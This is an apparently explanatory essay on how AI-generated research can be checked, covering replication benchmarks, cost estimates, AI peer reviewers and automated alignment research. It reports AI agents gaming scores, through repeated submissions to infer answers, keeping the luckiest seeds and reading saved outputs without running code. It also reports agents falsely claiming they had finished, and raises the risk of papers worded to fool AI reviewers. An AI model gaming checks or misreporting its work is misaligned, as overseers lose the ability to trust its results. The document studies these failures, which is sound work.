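Before running an ablation, someone has to decide which components to remove and what to replace them with. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can make these choices. In one task, the model reads 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations for each. A panel of language models then compares the proposals with the ablations the authors ran. In the other task, the model reads 350 conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations for each, and the panel compares these with the ablations reviewers requested.

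The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks. Ten PhD students also tried the first task, on one paper each. They scored 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4, on a measure that combines how many of the real ablations were found with how few irrelevant ones were proposed. The models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement, and they often suggested changing a numerical setting instead.

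Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. The authors' ablations are also an imperfect answer key, since authors may prefer ablations that make their method look good. But when Abramovich and Chechik reviewed 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals, 58 matched the authors' ablations and only 7 of the others were valuable. Running the remaining 40 with three seeds each would have wasted 120 training runs. Better planning could therefore save compute, though each run would still need the same amount.

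### Rerunning a paper's code

Checking a whole paper can start with rerunning its code. *CORE-Bench* (2024) measures how well AI agents do this. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the right software, find the right script, run it and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a classifier was.

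Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded on the benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. In between, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded a score of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 45 hardest test tasks. The run cost $73, or $1.62 per paper.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what the agents had done. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from files the authors had saved, without running anything. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 100% and four other agents tied at 97.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 51% with the benchmark's own agent software, which connects a model to its tools, and 95% with OpenAI's Codex. The low scores of 2025 came from the benchmark's software, so they may understate what those models could do.

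The agents judged their own work poorly. In repeated runs, five of them succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence hardly distinguished successes from failures. Someone using such an agent to check papers therefore can't save effort by reviewing only the results it was unsure about.

A near-perfect score also doesn't mean that agents can rerun nearly every paper, because the tasks come from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code packaged to run. The benchmark's creators also kept only the papers they could reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a bias towards projects that already work.

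Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study on 20 other papers, about half of them award winners in machine learning and the rest from social science. Five people made 50 attempts, each to reproduce one result from a paper, and had an agent's help in half of them. Unaided attempts took 2.1 times as long as assisted ones, and five of the 25 reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did everything after the person started it. The participants also co-wrote the study. They had chosen papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computation, so the study shows how much labour an agent saves when compute is not an obstacle.

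### Reproducible results from faulty code

A successful rerun shows that the authors' code and data produce the published numbers, but the code can still be wrong. For example, rerunning a script that cuts off long documents gives the same misleading accuracy.

Some figures on how often this happens come from economics and political science. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, summarises *AI is writing more research code. Who is reviewing it?*, a 3 November post by a World Bank team. The post reports an audit of 110 published articles, of which 85% were computationally reproducible and 26 contained substantive coding errors. Even if all 16 or 17 articles that were not reproducible had such errors, at least nine others had them too, although their code reproduced the published results.

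A substantive error doesn't always overturn a paper's conclusion, and these articles are not about machine learning, where the rate could differ. But the audit shows that a rerun can miss serious errors. The World Bank team has released instructions for an AI agent to read research code and apply more than 60 checks without running it. The agent uses little compute and looks for errors that a rerun would repeat, but a person still has to decide whether each reported problem is real.

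### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

A full replication avoids inheriting the authors' bugs, because the checker writes new code from the paper's description. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests AI agents on this task with 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent may not look at the authors' code and must write its own, along with a script that runs all the experiments. The testers then run that script on a fresh machine.

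The benchmark's creators wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its original authors. The rubrics split the 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, each about whether the code is right, whether it ran or whether the results match. An attempt's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. Even the original authors' code isn't expected to score 100%, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

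Agents had up to 12 hours per paper. In the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%. Every other model often stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The scripts that agents wrote ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes. In a variant that stopped it from finishing early, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4%. Machine learning PhDs, who could use AI assistants, made three attempts at each of several papers. On three of those papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model had been ahead in the first hours but then barely improved.

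These scores date from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave a coding agent a procedure for turning each claim into a target and recording evidence for it. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs over four papers. But the runs differed in how they divided a paper into targets and in how closely their numbers agreed with the published ones. This is weaker evidence than a high score on PaperBench would be, because it covers so few papers and the agent defined its own targets.

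Someone also has to check the replication. Grading one attempt by hand took Starace and colleagues tens of hours. They mostly used a language model instead, which cost $66 per attempt and agreed fairly well with human graders. Running o1 for 12 hours cost about $400, so automatic grading added about a sixth to the cost of an attempt. The automatic grader also relied on the rubrics, which took several weeks per paper to write. A sceptic checking an arbitrary paper has no rubric and must first decide what would count as a successful replication.

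### Estimating the ratios

These figures give a rough idea of the checking ratio for a whole paper, with some further assumptions:

- The paper took one researcher 500 hours, at $100 an hour.
- The published experiments used a fifth of the total compute, and the rest went on tuning and failed ideas.
- A rerun takes a person three hours and repeats the published experiments once.
- A full replication takes 150 hours and twice the compute of the published experiments, because new code needs trial runs. At the pace of the PhDs in PaperBench, meeting every requirement would take about 116 hours, and the last requirements are probably harder than the first.
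- An agent that can do the full replication costs $500 to run, and a person spends 20 hours grading its work.

The table compares a paper that needed $10,000 of compute with one that needed $500,000. The checking ratio is in brackets.

| | $10,000 of compute | $500,000 of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the paper | $60,000 | $550,000 |
| Rerun by a person | $2,300 (0.04) | $100,300 (0.18) |
| Full replication by a person | $19,000 (0.32) | $215,000 (0.39) |
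| Full replication by an agent | $6,500 (0.11) | $202,500 (0.37) |

If a rerun is enough, the speed-up ceiling is about 27 for the small paper and 6.5 for the large one. If people have to replicate the papers in full, the ceilings are about 4.2 and 3.6. The least certain assumption is the share of compute that went to published experiments. If that share were half instead of a fifth, a full replication of the large paper would have a ratio of 0.94.

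The agent cuts the cost of a full replication by about two thirds for the small paper, where labour is most of the cost, but by only 6% for the large one, where labour is very little of it.

### What cheap replication changes

Agents can make replication much cheaper where labour is the main cost. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier efforts to reproduce social science needed hundreds of trained researchers and still covered a negligible share of the literature. Pielke argues in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that independent checking now takes far less time and far fewer resources. He writes mainly about economics and climate research, where a replicator can often reuse existing data and run the analysis on an ordinary computer, without training any models.

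A public event this summer tried to replicate machine learning papers on a large scale. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to point a coding agent at a conference paper and publish a log of what it found. The organisers offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that buys less than seven hours, which is too little to train a 300-million-parameter language model once on the usual amount of data. Participants could spend their own money, but many must have tested claims at a smaller scale than in the original papers.

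According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, making about three attempts per paper on average. An automatic judge counted 266 papers as fully reproduced and found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Difficulties mentioned in the summary include missing materials and small-scale tests.

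A conference can avoid the cost of repeating a paper's training by checking the training logs instead. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions that the checking agent at another conference, MLSys 2026, did this for some papers. Logs can expose a mismatch between a paper and its experiments, but they are the authors' own record, so a sceptic who relies on them still has to trust the authors about the training, the most expensive part of the work.

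### When a replication fails

At the ICML event, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. When a replication fails, the claim may be wrong, or the replicator may have introduced a bug, misread the method, tuned it badly or tested it at too small a scale.

How much a failure reveals depends on how often the replicator succeeds with claims that are true. Suppose a sceptic thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being right, and a wrong claim has a 5% chance of passing the replication by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives:

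| Chance of replicating a true claim | Claim is right, after a success | Claim is right, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 55% |
| 95% | 98% | 11% |

A successful replication is strong evidence for the claim in both cases. A failure by the less capable replicator still leaves a 55% probability that the claim is right. A second, independent failure would lower that to 39%, though attempts by two copies of the same model wouldn't be fully independent.

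Other large projects have also produced many failures whose causes are uncertain. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes work by SAI Labs, whose agents extracted claims from papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation and reran the experiments where they could. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Missing data, insufficient compute or an agent's own errors would also lower the count, so this result doesn't show that the other 84 papers are mostly wrong.

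Dong and colleagues measured how many failed checks pointed to a real problem. They had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference, using a checklist in which each paper's authors had stated what their code could and couldn't reproduce. The check failed for 85 of the 133, but in 68 of those cases the audit gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. A check can fail because the data are private, for example, or because the full experiment takes longer than the conference can allow. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair.

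Human reviewers approved 20 requests to the authors about missing code, crashes and mismatches between code and paper. The authors answered, often with corrected code, and the reviewers eventually closed every request, although some results remained unverified. Asking the authors is often the quickest way to find out why a replication failed, but it takes up the time of the people who know the work best, and the sceptic still has to check their explanation.

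Replicators can make very simple mistakes. Dong and colleagues mention that one replication in the ICML event compared running times in different units, and the organisers withdrew the verdict that the original paper's result was wrong.

A failed replication is more informative if the replicator reproduces the baseline first. If the new code matches the published baseline score but shows no gain from the new method, a general bug becomes a less likely explanation. The remaining explanations are that the claim is wrong or that there is a bug in the code for the new method, which a person can read closely. Reproducing the baseline takes extra training runs, which cost money even if an agent can launch them without help.

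## New methods proposed by AI research agents

Repeating a paper's experiments can show that its numbers are right. A researcher who proposes a new method also claims that the method is new, that it works, and that it works for the stated reason, and each of these claims needs a separate check.

Suppose an AI agent adds a term to a model's training loss and reports that accuracy rises from 75% to 77% because the term makes the model learn more from rare words. Someone has to search earlier work to find out whether the idea is new. One match shows that it isn't, but finding none doesn't prove that it is, especially since the same idea may go by another name. Someone also has to repeat the comparison with several seeds and a well-tuned baseline to find out whether the idea works.

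Testing the explanation requires a different experiment, such as applying the same term to words chosen at random. If accuracy still rises to 77%, the gain is real but doesn't depend on the words being rare, and anyone who designs a further method around rare words will probably waste their time.

No single score can cover all of these checks, because a method can be useful without being new, or the reverse. The material needed for the checks is also often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 working research systems, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking novelty, though the people classifying the systems agreed less often about this than about which files were public.

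### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the submissions graded what the agents produced.

One question was whether a language model's personas, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be measured and controlled as positions in a space of traits by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Without access to the correct answers, the alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that lowered accuracy, and stay silent when the difference was harmless.

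Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, a GPU budget and full access to the web. They did all of the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing GPU machines that kept crashing, running hundreds of experiments and writing the papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had expected. Of the eleven who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

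The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave a 2 to the personas paper and Viet Nguyen gave a 1 to the TabPFN paper.

### Why the authors rejected them

Nguyen's main objection was that the alarm already existed. The agent's paper described it in two incompatible ways. One description exactly matched a published method, and the other matched part of a different published method. A reviewer who hadn't worked on the problem could easily have missed this.

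Nguyen also doubted that the agent's method worked. It beat two established alarms, but only on data that the agent had altered artificially. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. The agent had written its own version of one rival method even though the official code was public, and that version may have been weaker than the official one. The agent also tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

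The problem with the personas paper was that its results might not mean what the agent said they meant. The agent had trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and measured success mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper about its behaviour has changed. Africa called the measure potentially circular. He also noted that one control was missing. The agent had compared its weight changes with random ones, but not with those produced by ordinary training on general instructions. Still, he gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

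Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents gave up these hypotheses after small tests, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Tests that small can easily miss a real improvement, as in autoresearch. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so money wasn't the constraint.

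To test whether the model or the agent software caused the earlier problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with a real change in the data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This assessment comes from the researchers' analysis of the run, which is weaker evidence than the original authors' reviews.

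Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also worked on the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the reviews are public, and several of the objections, such as those about the existing method and the word lists, are specific enough for other experts to check. A stronger model might well do better, and the researchers plan to test stronger models.

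### What the expert check cost

Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because such grading takes days. If a review takes two eight-hour days at $100 an hour, it costs $1,600. Those 16 hours are about 3% of the 500 hours assumed earlier for a person to produce a paper. The TabPFN agent spent about $1,200 on model use. If it also used 300 GPU-hours at $3 each, its paper cost $2,100, and the review cost about three quarters as much.

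Even this understates the cost of checking. The graders had already spent months on the questions, and another expert would first have had to learn what they knew. The graders were also rejecting the papers, which a reviewer can do after finding one fatal flaw. A reviewer who wants to rely on a paper has to complete every check. Two days of reading would not have replaced a replication, which by the earlier estimates costs about a third as much as producing the paper.

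### What peer review accepted

Most tests of AI research systems score them on a fixed metric, which doesn't suit open-ended questions like these. A few developers have instead submitted their systems' papers to a conference to see whether peer reviewers accept them. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, made by Sakana AI, the company behind the faulty kernel claims of 2025. The system proposes ideas, searches for similar papers, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), a critical assessment that calls the results mixed, reports Sakana's claim that a paper costs about $15. It adds that most readers of the company's announcements would think the system is fully functional.

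Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how Sakana tested a later version. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance, and the other two did not meet it. The higher-scoring paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

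The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At that rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would have been accepted. The team had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although nobody edited the papers. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. It lists the system's common faults as undeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the idea correctly, weak experimental method and inaccurate citations.

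Intology's AI system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues, who mention this case, argue that such an acceptance is weak evidence of a system's reliability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

Peer review is inconsistent enough that submitting many weak papers can get one accepted. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the other had rejected. If ten weak papers each independently have a 17% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one gets in is 84%. Reviewers also don't have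 to verify every technical detail or rerun any experiments, so even a fair acceptance doesn't show that the method works.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers do even worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. An earlier study found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried out the ideas.

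They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language models, without revealing where it came from. Nineteen ideas were by people and 24 by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Other experts then reviewed the projects without knowing the source of the ideas. The scores are out of 10:

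| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. They ended up scoring below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, so the result isn't a good guide to the ideas of current models.

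The finding about reviewers will probably hold up longer. On most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards, so an expert's opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for trying it. A review took about 52 minutes and cost $50, while each project cost roughly $2,700 in pay, plus computation.

Under the definitions used earlier, those 103 hours count as generation, because an untested idea isn't yet a result. This limits how much time can be saved by coming up with ideas faster. If a person takes ten hours to think of an idea and trying it takes 103, getting the idea instantly would reduce generation time by only 9%.

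### The case for AI reviewers

AI could also do the checking, and at current prices the case for this is strong. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors for about $0.30 a paper, less than a hundredth of what Si and colleagues paid for one human review. At that price, every paper could have dozens of reviews, including papers that no expert would volunteer to read.

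Different systems also detected different errors, and together the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. All eleven systems missed the other seven errors, whereas only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all if their misses had been independent. Checking with a second model therefore helps, but much less than an independent check would.

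AI reviewers also did well in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents could ask a copy of the model to review their work from the finished PDF alone. Over about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. For example, it pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing can succeed. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

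Human review is a modest standard to beat. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its decisions with ICLR's. On papers published after the model's training data ended, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment.

### Planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning

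Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general text of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted figure to percentages that add up to more than 100. Most altered copies contained four errors. The AI reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper, which gave a measure of false alarms.

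Three leading models reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request and once with 978 lines of instructions. They found these shares of the errors:

| | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
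| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short request, the choice of model made a difference of about 50 percentage points. An author or editor who sees only a favourable report can't tell how thoroughly the reviewer checked the paper. Two smaller open models built to review papers found fewer than 3% of the errors when tested on machine learning, their home field.

On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly wrong. But 67% of the complaints about mathematics in the machine learning papers were judged false. Someone has to investigate each false complaint, which adds to *v* even when the reviewer is free to run.

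Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did so in the astrophysics test. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, has to read them. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered the literature.

Zubeldia and colleagues mostly used language models to decide whether a reviewer had found an error, and checked those decisions by hand for only one paper. A more important limitation is that all the errors they planted were specific mistakes on the page. The benchmark doesn't test whether reviewers can judge novelty, notice missing controls or tell whether the experiments are adequate, and most of Africa and Nguyen's objections were about such problems. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM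 Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. In one case he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about the omission. A machine learning paper that leaves out 90 failed training runs would look just as complete.

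### Fooling an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can also be too generous. Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committee, though it rejected fewer of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Rejected papers aren't necessarily wrong, but a reviewer that accepts about half of them is a weak filter.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical. When reviewers objected to the substance of a paper, the agents mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats, which made the papers more honest but didn't fix the experiments.

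An agent that keeps rewriting a paper until an AI reviewer accepts it could improve the research, or it could find wording that hides the problem, much as Sakana's kernel system found the flaw in its harness. Zubeldia and colleagues list deliberate gaming as a risk but didn't test it. They varied the reviewer's instructions, which raised detection by as much as 40 points, but didn't vary the papers' style. Their results therefore don't show how far a paper's wording can sway a reviewer that is otherwise good at finding errors.

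Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, point out that polished prose becomes a weaker sign of quality as it gets easier to produce. They also argue that people would still have to be involved even if AI became much better at checking, because someone has to take responsibility for what enters the scientific record. This argument doesn't imply that a person has to repeat every check.

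### Why rare discoveries need stricter checks

How good a checker has to be depends on how many of the candidates are worth accepting. Avestimehr and colleagues derive a threshold from four quantities:

- *M*, the share of candidates that are both new and right;
- *U*, the share that are wrong;
- *r*, the probability that a right candidate passes the check;
- δ, the probability that a wrong one passes, which is the rate of false acceptance.

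Out of *N* candidates, about *rMN* new and right ones pass, along with δ*UN* wrong ones. Wrong results therefore accumulate faster than new right ones when

δ*U* > *rM*.

Suppose 1% of candidates are new and right, 49% are right but already known, and 50% are wrong, and right ones pass 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, 90 new right results pass. If δ, the share of wrong candidates that pass, is 1.8%, then 90 of the 5,000 wrong ones pass too. So δ has to stay below 1.8% for new right results to outnumber wrong ones among the candidates that pass.

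Most researchers would want a cleaner record than that. To keep the wrong share of these newly accepted results below *f*, the rate of false acceptance must satisfy

δ ≤ (*rM*/*U*) × *f*/(1 − *f*).

| New and right candidates | Highest δ if up to half may be wrong | Highest δ if up to a tenth may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.02% |

*M* tends to fall as agents use up the easy discoveries, so a check that was accurate enough at first can become inadequate even if its accuracy doesn't change. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Agents can avoid it if they also produce fewer wrong candidates, since the limit on δ rises as *U* falls. The calculation assumes that the checker judges each candidate independently and that new discoveries rarely turn up twice in the same batch.

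The AI reviewers tested so far miss errors at rates well above these limits. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions missed 19% of the errors planted in machine learning papers. If every wrong paper contained one such error and passed whenever the reviewer missed it, δ would be 19%. With *M* at 1%, more than ten wrong results would pass review for every new correct one. This comparison is rough because a real paper may have several errors, or one that nobody can find by reading.

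In the model, false acceptances can also affect later candidates, because accepted results go back into training the system that generates new ones. An accepted mistake can make similar mistakes more common and draw the system away from discoveries it hasn't made yet. Avestimehr and colleagues show that tying each new version to a fixed starting distribution limits this drift but doesn't remove the mistakes already accepted.

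An unreliable reviewer can still save work if experts check whatever it passes. Without any screening, experts in the first example would examine 100 candidates for each one that is both new and right. An AI reviewer that passes 90% of right candidates and 19% of wrong ones would reduce this only to about 61, because most of the candidates it passes are right but already known. If a reliable literature search removed the known ones, the number would drop to about 12. At $1,600 per candidate, expert review would still cost about $18,500 for each new method, not counting replication.

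## Alignment research with and without a score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including in untested situations. Researchers look for ways a system can go wrong, such as deceiving its users, and develop methods to detect these faults or remove them through training.

Some alignment research is nearly as easy to check as a GPU kernel. If a researcher claims to have made a model less sycophantic (less likely to agree with users who are wrong), a sceptic can put the same few hundred questions to the old and new versions and count the sycophantic answers from each. One of the hardest claims to check is that a future system, more capable than its builders, won't turn against them. No amount of compute can settle that, because the only direct test is to give the system the power to do serious harm and see what happens.

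### Three ways to judge research

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by the means people have of judging it:

- In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and which explanation fits the results. An example is the finding that training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave more generally.
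- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can decide the matter in time, so people have to think and argue. Examples include theories of what an agent is, and overall plans for making a very capable system safe.

The division depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people judge measurements and experiments fairly well but are much worse at judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where experts tend to keep disagreeing.

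Carlsmith is still hopeful, because AI agents could use experiments to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, some researchers propose that two AI systems should debate a hard question in front of a human judge. An agent can test this by picking questions with known answers, assigning one system the right answer and the other a wrong one, and recording which the judge believes. It could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed. Agents could run many such experiments. Carlsmith makes this case first for AI systems that aren't deliberately sabotaging the work, and treats sabotage as a separate problem.

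### Closing the gap between two models

The best-known test of AI agents on a scored alignment problem concerns weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task, so their feedback will contain mistakes. Researchers imitate this by training a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the teacher.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

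PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' accuracies, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. With a teacher accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Jiaxin Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise this score. The student model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000 in compute and model use.

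At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, the two researchers' time would have cost $11,200, so the agents did far better for roughly similar money. But the researchers only tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own. The study doesn't show what people would have achieved in 800 hours.

At the prices assumed earlier, a sceptic could check the result for $1,100, about 6% of what the agents' search cost. Each training run takes less than two hours, so this would cover 50 runs of two GPU-hours each and a day spent reading the code. Wen and colleagues also say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have.

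A rerun would repeat any flaw in the scoring, though, and the agents found several. The scoring server accepted unlimited submissions, so an agent could change its answer to one question at a time and work out the right answer from whether the score rose. Some agents also trained with many seeds and kept the luckiest run. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.

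According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the team found and disqualified entries that cheated in ways like these. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, so they may have missed others. Testing on harder questions wouldn't have exposed every trick, because some shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data worked on those questions too.

The team then tested the agents' two best methods on kinds of data the agents hadn't used during development. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The best human-tuned method scored about half as much on code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

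A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' own report gives its earlier score as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues tried only one idea, and they suspect it failed because of the crude way they read off the larger model's preferences.

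### Ten faults and 28 researchers

A single score on one problem is weak evidence about alignment research in general, and Anthropic concedes that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one GPU.

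The score came from three to five benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by neglecting one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

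They checked the results in three further ways:

- They used a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults.
- They applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.
- They used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods helped for almost every fault and length of conversation.

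Petri is the strongest of these tests, because Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to run on the other two. They also found that methods developed on only one benchmark didn't generalise, so the variety of the tests matters.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a researcher's idea made no clear difference to their results.

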